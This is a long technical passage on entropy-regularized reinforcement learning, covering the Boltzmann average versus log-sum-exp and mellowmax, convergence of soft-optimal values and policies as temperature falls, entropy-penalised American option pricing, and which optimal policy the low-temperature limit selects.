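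The gain is clearer for an agent that plans with a simulator. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2019), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, study how such an agent can estimate the value of one state to within ε. Given any state and action, the simulator returns a random reward and next state. The goal is to use as few simulator calls as possible, however many states there are.

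The sparse sampling algorithm of Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) solves the ordinary problem by looking ahead recursively. It estimates each action's value from about 1/ε² simulated outcomes, and the value of each outcome from about 1/ε² more. The recursion must go about log(1/ε) levels deep before discounting makes the rest negligible. The number of requests is therefore of order (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), up to constants in the exponent. This grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

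Grill and colleagues' algorithm, SmoothCruiser, avoids most of these requests because log-sum-exp is smooth. Let Q̂ be a rough estimate of the action values Q in a state. A straight-line approximation gives

lse(Q) ≈ lse(Q̂) + Σ p̂(a) [ Q(a) − Q̂(a) ],

where p̂ is the Gibbs policy for Q̂. The error of this approximation is at most the squared distance between Q and Q̂ divided by τ, so a rough estimate with an error of order √ε is accurate enough. It needs about 1/ε recursive calls, compared with 1/ε² for an estimate accurate to ε. The true values Q appear only in an average under p̂, so the algorithm can draw one action from p̂ and follow that action alone.

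The accuracy that the algorithm requires gets looser at each level, from ε to √ε and then to the fourth root of ε. The numbers of calls multiply to

1/ε × 1/ε^(1/2) × 1/ε^(1/4) × … ≤ 1/ε².

A final averaging step contributes another factor of 1/ε², so the total is of order 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the number of requests by about 16, whatever the discount factor. For the ordinary problem, Kearns and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(1/log(1/γ)) requests in the worst case. The exponent is about 9.5 for γ = 0.9 and 99.5 for γ = 0.99.

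SmoothCruiser estimates the soft value, though, which can exceed the ordinary one by up to τ log n/(1 − γ). Lowering τ narrows that gap but makes log-sum-exp less smooth, and as τ approaches zero the bound returns to that of sparse sampling. Grill and colleagues also say that the number of recursive calls makes the algorithm impractical in most situations. The result is best read as an explanation of why smoothness makes planning easier.

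### The Gibbs-weighted average

Researchers use the word "softmax" for the Gibbs policy, for log-sum-exp, and for a third quantity that is easy to confuse with log-sum-exp. This is the expected value of an action drawn from the Gibbs policy,

B(Q) = Σ p*(a) Q(a) = lse(Q) − τ H(p*),

also called the Boltzmann average. It tends to the maximum as the temperature falls, just as log-sum-exp does. It looks like the natural choice for an agent that randomises in order to explore and earns no bonus for doing so. But putting it in place of log-sum-exp in the Bellman equation breaks the convergence proof.

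The proof requires a non-expansion, a function that never changes by more than the largest change in any action value. The slope of the Boltzmann average is

∂B/∂Q(a) = p*(a) [ 1 + (Q(a) − B(Q))/τ ].

For log-sum-exp the slope is just p*(a). The slope of the Boltzmann average has an extra term because raising an action's value also makes the agent choose that action more often. The Boltzmann average lacks the entropy term whose change cancels this effect in log-sum-exp.

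With two actions, the slope of the Boltzmann average with respect to the better action's value peaks at about 1.10, when the gap between the values is 2.4τ. The slope with respect to the other value is then −0.10, so lowering that value raises the average. For example, if τ = 1 and the values are 2.4 and 0, raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises the average by 0.120, from 2.200 to 2.320. The average can change by at most about 1.20 times the larger of the two changes in value, a factor equal to the sum of the slopes' sizes.

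Discounting multiplies this gain by γ, so a discount factor of 0.98 leaves it at 1.18, still above 1. With two actions, the contraction argument works only if γ is below about 0.83. The gain is larger with more actions. For one good action and 99 equally poor ones, it is about 2.3 when the gap is 4.6τ.

### One equation, several solutions

A failed contraction proof does not mean that value iteration must fail, but it can. Consider a machine that pays 1 for staying and 40 for cashing out, with γ = 0.98 and τ = 1. Staying forever is worth 50. With the Boltzmann average, the equation for the machine's value is

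V = B(1 + 0.98V, 40),

and it has three solutions, 40.3, 42.8 and 50.0. Value iteration converges to the first from any guess below 42.8 and to the last from any guess above it.

Each solution is a consistent set of expectations. At V = 40.3 the agent stays with probability 0.63, so it expects to cash out soon even if it stays now. This makes staying worth only 40.5, which is why the agent often cashes out. At V = 50.0 it expects to keep staying, which makes staying attractive. With log-sum-exp the equation has only one solution, 50.002, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

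Michael Littman showed in his 1996 thesis that the Boltzmann average is not a non-expansion. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *A New Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first published decision process in which the average produces two fixed points. The process has two states (one terminal), two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. Both fixed points exist when the inverse temperature is between 16.53 and 16.78 (τ between about 0.0596 and 0.0605). Outside this range they found only one.

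They also ran SARSA, a learning algorithm named after the data it uses (state, action, reward, next state, next action). SARSA draws the next action a′ from its current policy and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′). Under a Gibbs policy, the average of Q(s′, a′) over the draws is the Boltzmann average. With a step size of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 16.53 (16.55 in the version published in 2017), the estimates never settled, because random errors kept pushing them from near one fixed point to near the other.

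Asadi and Littman generated 200 random decision processes to find out how common such failures are. Value iteration with the Boltzmann average did not finish within 1,000 rounds on eight of them, and three had more than one fixed point. The problem is therefore uncommon, at least in processes generated this way.

### Mellowmax

To fix this, Asadi and Littman replaced the Boltzmann average with log-mean-exp, which they call mellowmax. It equals lse(Q) − τ log n, so it is a non-expansion like log-sum-exp, and value iteration with it always converges to a single solution. On the same 200 random processes, mellowmax never failed and took 201 rounds on average, compared with 232 for the Boltzmann average.

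SARSA also needs a policy whose expected action value equals the mellowmax value. Many policies satisfy this condition, and Asadi and Littman choose the one with the most entropy. It is another Gibbs policy, but its temperature varies from state to state, and the agent computes it with a numerical root-finder. For actions worth 1 and 0 at τ = 0.5, mellowmax is 0.717, so the agent must take the better action with probability 0.717, whereas the ordinary Gibbs policy would take it with probability 0.881. The lower probability corresponds to a temperature of 1.08, more than twice the original τ.

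In the maximum-entropy framework, the agent gets the same value without the search. It keeps the Gibbs policy for τ and subtracts the KL penalty from that policy's expected value, which gives 0.881 − 0.164 = 0.717. The Boltzmann average fails because the agent acts on a Gibbs policy but leaves the penalty or bonus out of its values.

In Asadi and Littman's experiments, SARSA with the mellowmax policy converged quickly on the example where the Boltzmann version had failed to converge. On a task in which a taxi collects several passengers, it did no worse than a Boltzmann policy, and both earned far more reward than an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one. The extra stability did not seem to reduce useful exploration.

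### A defence of the average

The Boltzmann average can still be useful when the values are only estimates. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2019) used it to replace the hard maximum in the updates of a deep Q-network, which learns action values with a neural network. They left the exploration rule unchanged, so any difference in scores came from the update. They also tried mellowmax in place of the maximum. The mean test scores on six Atari games, over five runs each, were as follows.

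| Game | Hard maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Their explanation is that the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, because it favors actions whose errors are positive. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The maximum of the estimates has a mean of 0.5, and their Boltzmann average at τ = 1 has a mean of 0.38. Mellowmax reduces the bias further, to 0.22, which fits its similar scores. Log-sum-exp would increase the bias, since it is never below the maximum.

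The comparison somewhat favours the two softer updates, because Song and colleagues tried three temperatures for each and reported the best, while the hard maximum has no temperature to tune. They also tested the average in double Q-learning, an established method for reducing overestimation, and the results depended on the temperature. At τ = 0.2 the average raised the score on five of the six games but cut it on Seaquest from 5,695 to 2,701. At τ = 1 the Seaquest score fell to 272.

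The Boltzmann average is at most τ log n below the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) shows that, even where value iteration with this average fails to converge, its eventual error relative to the ordinary optimal value is at most τ log n/(1 − γ). For the machine with a prize of 40, this bound is 34.7, and the worst of the three solutions is 9.7 too low. A fixed low temperature therefore keeps the result close to the ordinary optimal value, though it does not guarantee a unique solution.

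## Lowering the temperature: how fast values and losses converge

A designer who cares only about reward can still use the soft equations and lower the temperature until the entropy bonus hardly matters. How low it has to go depends on which of two errors the designer wants to reduce. The excess is how far the soft value lies above the hard value, and it matters to someone who uses the soft value to estimate the hard one. The loss is the reward given up by following the soft-optimal policy instead of an ordinary optimal one, and it matters to someone who deploys the policy.

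### A single choice

Let m be the largest action value. Factoring exp(m/τ) out of the sum in log-sum-exp gives

lse(Q) = m + τ log Σ exp( −(m − Q(a))/τ ).

Each best action contributes 1 to this sum, and every other term vanishes as τ falls to zero because its exponent goes to minus infinity. If k actions tie for best, the sum tends to k and the excess behaves like τ log k, which tends to zero. So log-sum-exp tends to the maximum whether or not there are ties.

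The excess shrinks exponentially in 1/τ when there is a single best action, but only linearly in τ when there is a tie. With a single best action, log k is zero and only the vanishing terms remain. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the excess is at most τ(n − 1) exp(−g/τ), where g is the gap between the best action and the second best.

The loss behaves differently. With two actions and a gap Δ > 0, the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)) and gives up Δ whenever it does, so

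loss = Δ / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)).

The softplus table lists this loss for a gap of 1 as the value given up. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.000045, ten times the excess of 0.0000045. At low temperatures the loss is about Δ/τ times the excess, so the soft value can be very close to the maximum while the policy is noticeably worse. At a tie the excess is larger than the loss, because any lottery between two equally good actions loses nothing while the excess is τ log 2.

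### The worst gap for a given temperature

The formula for the loss is exponential in Δ/τ, but a designer usually has to pick τ without knowing Δ. To derive the worst gap, which the section on two actions gave without proof, write x = Δ/τ, so that the loss is τ × x/(1 + eˣ). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + eˣ = x eˣ, or

(x − 1) eˣ = 1,

whose solution is x ≈ 1.278. Substituting eˣ = 1/(x − 1) back into the loss reduces it to τ(x − 1), or about 0.278τ. At this gap the agent takes the worse action 22 per cent of the time.

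| τ | Loss at a gap of 1 | Loss at a gap of 0.1 | Loss at a gap of 0.01 | Loss at the worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.0475 | 0.00498 | 0.278 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.0269 | 0.00475 | 0.0278 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0000045 | 0.00269 | 0.00278 |

For each fixed gap, the loss changes little until the temperature drops below the gap, and then it falls rapidly. But at every temperature τ, the loss in a problem with a gap of 1.278τ has not yet begun this rapid fall. A bound that covers all problems can therefore be no better than linear in τ, even though the loss in each one eventually falls exponentially.

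The largest possible loss grows with the number of actions. With one good action and 99 equally poor ones, the condition becomes (x − 1) eˣ = 99, and the largest loss is 2.63τ, at a gap of 3.63τ. The excess and the loss add up to the entropy bonus, so neither can exceed τ log n, which is 4.61τ here.

### The linear bound for a decision process

For any policy π, let ℋ^π(s) be its discounted entropy, the expected sum of γᵗ H(π(· | Sₜ)) from state s. The soft value of π is then V^π + τℋ^π. Let π* be an ordinary optimal policy and π_τ the soft-optimal one. In every state,

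V* ≤ V* + τℋ^π* = V_τ^π*

≤ V_τ = V^π_τ + τℋ^π_τ

≤ V^π_τ + τ log n/(1 − γ).

The middle inequality holds because π_τ is the best policy for the soft objective. So the loss, V* − V^π_τ, is at most τ log n/(1 − γ), the same bound as for the excess. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise derives near-optimality from the log n bound on entropy. As Müller and Cayci point out, this kind of argument uses neither the rewards nor any special property of entropy, so it also works for other bounded bonuses.

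### The exponential rate

For a fixed decision process, Müller and Cayci prove that the loss falls much faster. Let Δ now be the smallest shortfall V*(s) − Q*(s, a) of any suboptimal action in any state. If every state is reachable, the loss for τ ≤ 1 is at most a constant times

τ^(−c) exp(−Δ/τ),

where c is the discounted KL divergence from the reference policy to the optimal policy that is closest to it. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential and a different power of τ, so no larger exponent is possible.

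Müller and Cayci multiply every value and advantage by 1 − γ, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total instead of 1/(1 − γ). They divide by 1 − γ in the definition of Δ, which restores the units used here. Without that division, the exponent is too small by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99.

The machine that pays 1 for staying and 8 for cashing out has Δ = 2, because V* is 10. If the agent cashes out with probability r at each decision, the expected discounted number of decisions is 1/(0.1 + 0.9r). Cashing out gives up 2, so the expected discounted loss is 2r/(0.1 + 0.9r).

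| τ | Probability of cashing out | Loss | Excess | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.839 | 0.698 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.274 | 0.079 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.00033 | 0.0067 | 0.0008 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.69 |

At τ = 0.1 the linear bound still allows a loss of 0.69, while the true loss is negligible.

### Temperature as time

The proof treats t = 1/τ as time. At t = 0 the temperature is infinite and the agent plays the reference policy. As t grows, the soft-optimal policies trace a curve towards the optimum. Müller and Cayci show that this curve is a gradient flow of the ordinary reward, meaning that it always moves in the direction of steepest increase. "Steepest" depends on how one measures distance between policies, and here the measure is the one behind natural policy gradient. Along the curve,

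d/dt log π_t(a | s) = Q^π_t(s, a) − V^π_t(s).

The right-hand side is the ordinary advantage of action a under the current policy, without any bonus.

For a single choice, log π_t(a) equals tQ(a) minus a normalising term, so its slope in t is Q(a) minus the average action value, as the formula states. For many steps, V_τ/τ is the maximum of tV^π + ℋ^π over policies. Its slope in t is V^π_t, because small changes to the optimal policy have no first-order effect on this objective. By the Bellman equation, the slope of Q_τ/τ is then Q^π_t. The formula follows because log π_t equals Q_τ/τ minus V_τ/τ.

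The general proof is harder because reward is not a concave function of the policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding entropy does not generally make the objective concave unless the temperature is unreasonably large. Müller and Cayci avoid the problem by representing a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Reward is linear in these frequencies, and standard results on gradient flows of linear programs apply.

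The exponential rate now comes out of the linear one. A version of the linear bound shows that at time t the advantages are at most c/t above their final values. A suboptimal action has a final advantage of −Δ or less, so the logarithm of its probability falls at a rate of at least Δ − c/t. Integrating from time 1 to t gives a total fall of at least

Δ(t − 1) − c log t.

The first term gives the exponential, and the second gives the power of τ. Once the bad actions are this rare, the loss must be small too.

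That power can make the bound numerically useless. With four actions, a uniform reference policy and γ = 0.99, c can be as large as 139. If Δ is 0.1, the product of the power and the exponential drops below 1 only when τ is under about 0.00008. The theorem establishes the convergence rate, but a designer can't use it to choose a suitable temperature.

The rate is also specific to Shannon entropy. For Tsallis entropies with index q below 1, Müller and Cayci prove that the loss falls only as τ^(1/(1 − q)), which is τ² at q = 1/2. For q above 1, the loss in a single choice reaches exactly zero at a positive temperature, because the agent gives the inferior actions zero probability.

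### The soft value to first order

When actions tie, the excess has a part proportional to τ, and in a decision process this part has a simple meaning. Let h(s) be the largest discounted entropy ℋ^π(s) among the ordinary optimal policies. An agent that follows the policy with this entropy scores V* + τh, so V_τ is at least that much. On the other side, V_τ = V^π_τ + τℋ^π_τ, and V^π_τ is at most V*. Together,

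h ≤ (V_τ − V*)/τ ≤ ℋ^π_τ.

As τ falls, the loss vanishes, so π_τ comes arbitrarily close to the set of optimal policies. Discounted entropy is a continuous function of the policy, so ℋ^π_τ cannot stay above h by any fixed amount. The middle term therefore tends to h, which means that

V_τ = V* + τh + a remainder that vanishes faster than τ.

If every state has a single best action, h is zero and the linear term disappears. If the machine's prize is instead 10, staying and cashing out tie. Cashing out ends the game and staying leads back to the same state, so h = log(1 + exp(0.9h)), which gives h = 1.802. The soft value is then exactly 10 + 1.802τ at every temperature, and the loss is zero. The next section covers which policy the agent approaches when several are optimal.

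The remainder is exponentially small. When the soft Bellman operator is applied to V* + τh, the optimal actions alone reproduce V* + τh exactly, and each suboptimal action adds a term with a factor of at most exp(−Δ/τ). The operator therefore changes this function by at most a constant times τ exp(−Δ/τ). Because the operator is a contraction, V_τ differs from V* + τh by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that change.

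This also removes the power of τ from the upper bound on the loss. Substituting the expansion into the Gibbs formula shows that the probability of a suboptimal action is exp(−shortfall/τ) times a factor that tends to a constant. At low temperatures, the loss is therefore at most a constant times exp(−Δ/τ), though the constant can be very large when γ is close to 1.

### From above and from below

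As the temperature falls, the soft value approaches V* from above with an entropy bonus, which can't lower a policy's value, and from below with a KL penalty to a reference policy, which can't raise it. The numbers below are for the three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, with a uniform reference policy.

| τ | Log-sum-exp | Log-mean-exp | Expected reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2955 | 0.746 | 0.851 |
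| 0.1 | 1.0127 | 0.903 | 0.976 |
| 0.05 | 1.0009 | 0.946 | 0.996 |
| 0.02 | 1.0000009 | 0.978 | 0.99999 |

Both formulas give the same policy and therefore the same loss. But the log-mean-exp value still has an error of about τ log 3, while the log-sum-exp error is already negligible. So the value can converge slowly even when the policy converges quickly.

The difference comes from a property of p-norms. With p = 1/τ, log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the p-norm of the numbers exp(Q(a)), and a p-norm falls towards the largest number as p grows. If the terms have weights that sum to 1, the p-norm becomes a kind of average, which rises towards the largest number. Jhaveri and colleagues use this to prove that, with a reference policy, soft action values rise monotonically as the temperature falls, even for continuous states and actions.

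The gap between V* and the soft value depends on the reference policy. Suppose that in every state the reference gives the best actions a total probability of at least ρ. An agent that follows the reference policy restricted to the best actions loses no reward and incurs a KL penalty of at most τ log(1/ρ) per step, so the soft value is at most τ log(1/ρ)/(1 − γ) below V*. This bound is infinite if ρ is zero.

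### When the limit is not the maximum

With continuous actions, ρ can be zero even if the reference policy covers every part of the action set. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example with one state, in which the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and the reference policy is uniform. The reward is 1 for picking exactly 1/2 and 0 for any other number. The best achievable reward is 1. But a single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution and contributes nothing to an integral, so for a single choice the soft value is

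τ log ∫ exp(r(a)/τ) da = τ log 1 = 0

at every temperature. The soft-optimal policy is uniform at every temperature as well, and it earns nothing.

In general, the limit solves a Bellman equation in which the maximum ignores any set of actions that has reference probability zero. The limit equals V* if the actions are discrete and the reference gives each one positive probability. It also equals V* under regularity conditions that make the optimal action values continuous, because actions near the best one are then nearly as good. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that when the two values differ, the lower one is the most that current methods for continuous control can achieve, since policies such as normal distributions select an isolated point with probability zero. A deterministic policy could still pick 1/2, but a learner that samples at random would never discover the reward.

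Widening the target to an interval of length 0.001 around 1/2, where the reward is 1, lets the soft value approach that maximum, but only at low temperatures. The agent chooses an action in the interval with probability 0.13 at τ = 0.2 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1. The soft value is 0.03 at τ = 0.2, 0.31 at τ = 0.1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.01, where it falls short of 1 by almost exactly τ log 1000.

Even a smooth peak inside the interval rules out the exponential rate, because there is no gap between the best action's reward and those of its neighbours. Suppose the reward is −b(a − 1/2)² for some b > 0. At low temperatures the Gibbs policy is close to a normal distribution with variance τ/(2b), so the expected loss is about b times this variance, which is τ/2 regardless of b. The soft value is below the maximum reward by about (τ/2) log(b/(πτ)), a gap that shrinks slightly more slowly than linearly in τ.

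### American options

A convergence rate of τ times a logarithm also appears for American options, whose holders choose when to exercise. In continuous time, a random exercise rule is described by an exercise rate g, where g dt is the probability that the holder exercises within the next short interval dt. The ordinary optimal exercise rate is zero outside the stopping region and infinite inside it, which gives a gradient-based algorithm little useful gradient information.

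Chee, Frikha and Li (2026), in *A Monotone Limit Approach to Entropy-Regularized American Options*, charge the holder

τ( g log g − g + 1 )

per unit of time. This is the rate at which KL divergence builds up between exercising at rate g and exercising at rate 1, so it is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If P is the payoff from exercising now and v the option's current value, the best rate is exp((P − v)/τ). It changes smoothly across the boundary and stays finite.

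When the exercise rate is optimal, the chance to exercise adds value at a net rate of τ(exp((P − v)/τ) − 1). For any fixed P − v, this rises as τ falls, so the penalised value rises too. Chee and colleagues prove that the penalised value converges to the true option price from below. Under extra conditions on the payoff, which a standard put option satisfies, the error is at most a constant times τ(1 + log(1/τ)). They present monotone convergence as the main advantage of their version over an earlier method, which used the penalty g log g − g, without the 1.

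The method's test case is a three-year option to buy the more valuable of two stocks for 100. The benchmark is a binomial tree, a standard method that works backwards through a grid of possible stock prices.

| Starting stock price | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 | Binomial tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.063 | 8.380 | 8.428 | 8.296 |
| 100 | 14.017 | 14.362 | 14.412 | 14.211 |
| 110 | 21.613 | 21.971 | 22.021 | 21.799 |

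The prices rise as the temperature falls, as the theory predicts. But they exceed the benchmark at the two lower temperatures, by 1.0 to 1.6 per cent at τ = 0.001, although the exact penalised value cannot exceed the true price. The error probably comes from the numerical approximation, which uses 100 time steps and a regression on simulated price paths. An older method that caps the exercise rate and uses no entropy overestimates the price by nearly the same amount, giving 14.408 for a starting price of 100.

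The changes between columns are more informative than the prices themselves. Lowering τ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the price about one-seventh as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01. If the error were exactly proportional to τ(1 + log(1/τ)), the fraction would be 1/5.7, so the results are roughly in line with the proven rate.

Low temperatures also slowed the computation. Wherever the current estimate was below the payoff, each round raised it by only about τ. To reach τ = 0.001, Chee and colleagues therefore started at τ = 0.1 and lowered the temperature in stages, running 500 rounds at each.

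In a companion paper, *Entropy-regularized penalization schemes and reflected BSDEs with singular generators*, Chee, Frikha and Li (2026) combine the cap with entropy by letting the holder draw the exercise rate at random from the interval between 0 and a cap N. The value again stays below the true price if the entropy term is a KL penalty relative to the uniform distribution on that interval. A plain entropy bonus can raise the value above the price by up to τ log N per unit of time, so N must not grow too fast as τ falls. They set N = 1/τ, which gives an error of the same order as before.

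When the entropy version was tested against the same benchmark prices, its computed price for a starting price of 100 rose from 13.246 at τ = 0.1 to 14.227 at τ = 0.001, which is 0.016 above the binomial tree's price. Solving the same equation by policy improvement gave 14.350, so at τ = 0.001 the choice of numerical method affected the price more than the entropy did.

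## Lowering the temperature: which optimal policy remains

When several actions tie for best, an agent without an entropy bonus can split its probability among them in any way. But at every positive temperature, the soft problem has only one optimal policy. If these policies converge as the temperature falls, the limit is one particular optimal policy for the problem without the bonus. The choice of policy matters because policies with the same expected reward can visit different states and carry different risks.

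For a single choice with fixed action values, the Gibbs formula gives all the best actions the same weight, and the relative weights of the others go to zero as τ does. If k actions tie for best, each has probability 1/k in the limit. With a reference policy, the best actions keep their reference proportions, and the probabilities of the other actions go to zero.

### A tie that does not end evenly

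This argument fails over several steps because the action values also change with the temperature. They include the bonuses for later choices, which shrink in proportion to τ. But the Gibbs formula divides the values by τ, so the bonuses' effect on the policy does not shrink.

Suppose action A leads to a state with one action, worth 1, and action B leads to a state with two actions, worth 1 each. The process then ends. The soft values of the two states are 1 and 1 + τ log 2, so

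Q_τ(A) = γ and Q_τ(B) = γ + γτ log 2.

The difference divided by τ is γ log 2, so the odds of B are 2^γ to 1 and its probability is

2^γ / (1 + 2^γ).

This probability is 2/3 for γ = 1 and 0.651 for γ = 0.9. The temperature cancels, so the probability is the same at every temperature and its limit is not one half, even though A and B earn the same reward.

Ties like this are common in grids. If an agent's goal is two squares to the right and one square up, moving right first leaves two shortest routes and moving up first leaves one. As the temperature falls, the odds of moving right first approach 2^γ to 1.

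Near-ties behave like ties until the temperature is very low. If the action after A is worth 1.001 instead of 1, A is strictly better, so its probability must tend to 1 as τ → 0. But with γ = 0.9, the agent still takes B with probability 0.649 at τ = 0.1 and 0.431 at τ = 0.001. This probability falls close to zero, to 0.0002, only at τ = 0.0001.

### The optimal policy with the most entropy

For any finite decision process, the soft-optimal policies converge to the ordinary optimal policy with the largest discounted entropy. With a KL penalty, the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest discounted KL divergence from the reference. Jhaveri et al. prove the KL version, as do Müller and Cayci, who call the limit the "generalized maximum entropy optimal policy".

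The proof compares objectives, as in the previous section. At every temperature, the soft-optimal policy π_τ has at least as much discounted entropy as any ordinary optimal policy. Otherwise the ordinary policy would have a higher soft objective, because its reward is at least as high.

The policies of a finite process form a closed and bounded set, so π_τ converges along some sequence of temperatures falling to zero. The loss of reward vanishes, so the limit is an ordinary optimal policy. Discounted entropy is continuous in the policy, so the limit also has at least as much discounted entropy as every other optimal policy.

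We still have to rule out different limits along different sequences. The ordinary optimal policies are exactly those that use only optimal actions. Finding the one with the most entropy is therefore itself a soft problem, with zero rewards, a temperature of 1 and only the optimal actions available. Such a problem has a single policy that is optimal from every state, so every sequence has the same limit.

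Jhaveri and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, by treating the penalty as a strictly convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They claim strict convexity for all joint distributions of states and actions, but this fails because the penalty changes linearly between two distributions with the same policy and different state frequencies. Their proof still holds because it only compares frequencies that arise from the same starting distribution, and these can differ only if the policies do.

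In the two-branch example, every policy that never wastes reward is optimal. An agent that takes B with probability p and then chooses evenly has discounted entropy

h(p) + γp log 2,

where h is the binary entropy. The derivative is zero when log((1 − p)/p) = −γ log 2, so the odds of B are 2^γ to 1, as the theorem requires. With γ = 0.9 the discounted entropy is 1.053 at this p and 1.005 at one half. The agent gives up some randomness now in order to reach the state with two options more often.

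The first-order expansion of the soft value, V* + τh(s), gives the limit explicitly. Here h(s) is the largest discounted entropy of any optimal policy from state s. Substituting the expansion into the Gibbs formula gives, for each optimal action a,

π₀(a | s) = exp( γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) ).

If transitions are deterministic and N(s) = exp(h(s)), then N(s) is the sum of N(s′)^γ over the optimal actions. If there is also no discounting and the process always ends, N(s) is the number of optimal paths from s, and the limiting policy makes all of them equally likely. Discounting gives less weight to later choices.

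The limit can be far from an even split, as it is for the machine that pays 1 for staying. If the prize for cashing out is 10 and γ = 0.9, staying and cashing out tie, and h is 1.802. The agent then cashes out with probability exp(−1.802), or 0.165, at each step. It makes about six decisions on average before the game ends, compared with two if it chose evenly. Staying is more likely because it leads to another choice.

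An algorithm can reach the same policy without an entropy bonus. The soft-optimal policies trace a gradient flow of the ordinary reward, as the previous section explained. Müller and Cayci therefore conclude that continuous-time natural policy gradient with no penalty converges to the optimal policy closest to its starting policy in discounted KL divergence. They contrast this with an earlier discrete-time method that reaches the maximum-entropy optimal policy by gradually reducing an entropy bonus.

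### When the limit is uniform

The result for a single choice does not always carry over to decision processes, because the optimal soft action values change as the temperature falls. Belomestny and colleagues remark in passing that the soft-optimal policy approximates a uniform distribution over the best actions as the temperature goes to zero, which would be true if the action values stayed fixed.

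The remark is nevertheless correct in a state if all its optimal actions lead to the same expected value of h, because the formula for π₀ then gives them equal probability. The limit is always uniform over the optimal actions if γ = 0, or if the tied actions have the same effect on the next state. It is also uniform if every state has the same number k of optimal actions, because h is then log k/(1 − γ) everywhere. If each state has only one optimal action, the limit chooses it with probability 1.

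Using a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus can also change the limit. In the two-branch example, a uniform reference policy is already optimal and following it incurs no penalty, so with the KL penalty the agent takes B with probability one half at every temperature. If the state that follows A is given a second action, worth 0, the agent has to depart from the reference there to avoid it. This incurs a penalty of about τ log 2 at low temperatures, and the odds of B again tend to 2^γ.

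### Using two temperatures

A designer can get an even split by separating the two roles of the temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues compute the soft action values at a temperature σ and draw actions from the Gibbs policy for those values at a higher temperature τ. Both temperatures fall to zero, but σ falls fast enough that σ/τ also tends to zero. They call this the "temperature decoupling gambit", after the chess term for a sacrifice that brings a later advantage. The agent sacrifices optimality in the soft problem, since its policy is not optimal at either temperature.

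The limit is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions in each state and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a uniform reference, the agent chooses evenly among all the optimal actions.

This is because the bonuses or penalties for later steps now shrink faster than the temperature that divides them. Earlier sections showed that if the reference gives the optimal actions at least some fixed total probability in every state, the soft action values at temperature σ are within a constant times σ of the ordinary ones. They also showed that an error of ε in the values moves the Gibbs policy at temperature τ by at most ε/τ. The agent's policy is therefore within a constant times σ/τ of the Gibbs policy for the fixed values Q*, to which the result for a single choice applies. With equal temperatures, σ/τ is 1 and the bound does not shrink.

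The same reasoning applies to an entropy bonus. In the two-branch example, the values differ by γσ log 2, so the odds of B are 2^(γσ/τ) to 1. With σ = τ², the exponent is γτ, which tends to zero. For γ = 0.9, the probabilities of B are as follows.

| τ | σ = τ² | One temperature | Two temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.651 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.651 | 0.516 |
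| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.651 | 0.502 |

A faster schedule brings the policy closer to its limit at the same τ. With σ = τ³, the probability is already 0.502 at τ = 0.1.

As σ/τ shrinks, the method approaches Boltzmann exploration. The two limits match the two kinds of driver in Ziebart and colleagues' road map. Without discounting, a single temperature makes the three routes equally likely, while two temperatures make the branches at each fork equally likely.

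Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the even split is easier to understand and control because it depends only on the optimal action values and the reference policy, while the limit with a single temperature also depends on where each action leads. In their example, a designer wants the agent to avoid an action, such as using a controversial phrase in generated text, unless the best result requires it. Even if the designer gives that action a small reference probability, an agent with a single temperature may still choose it often.

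For example, suppose the unwanted action has reference probability 0.01, the alternative has 0.99, and both are optimal. After the unwanted action, the agent can follow the reference forever without losing reward. After the alternative, every later state has only one optimal action, which has reference probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the KL penalties in those states add up to τ × 9 log 2, discounted to the time of the choice. The odds of the unwanted action therefore tend to 2⁹/99, or about 5.2 to 1, and its probability tends to 0.84. With two temperatures, the probability tends to 0.01.

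### A test with three states

Jhaveri and colleagues compared the two methods on a process with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They used a uniform reference policy, set σ = τ², and estimated the policies with soft Q-learning. The results agreed in two of the states. In the third, the two-temperature method approached an even split between the actions, while the single-temperature policies, in their words, "collapse" to one action. They explain that the single-temperature method filters out some optimal actions so that the policy acts more uniformly in the long run.

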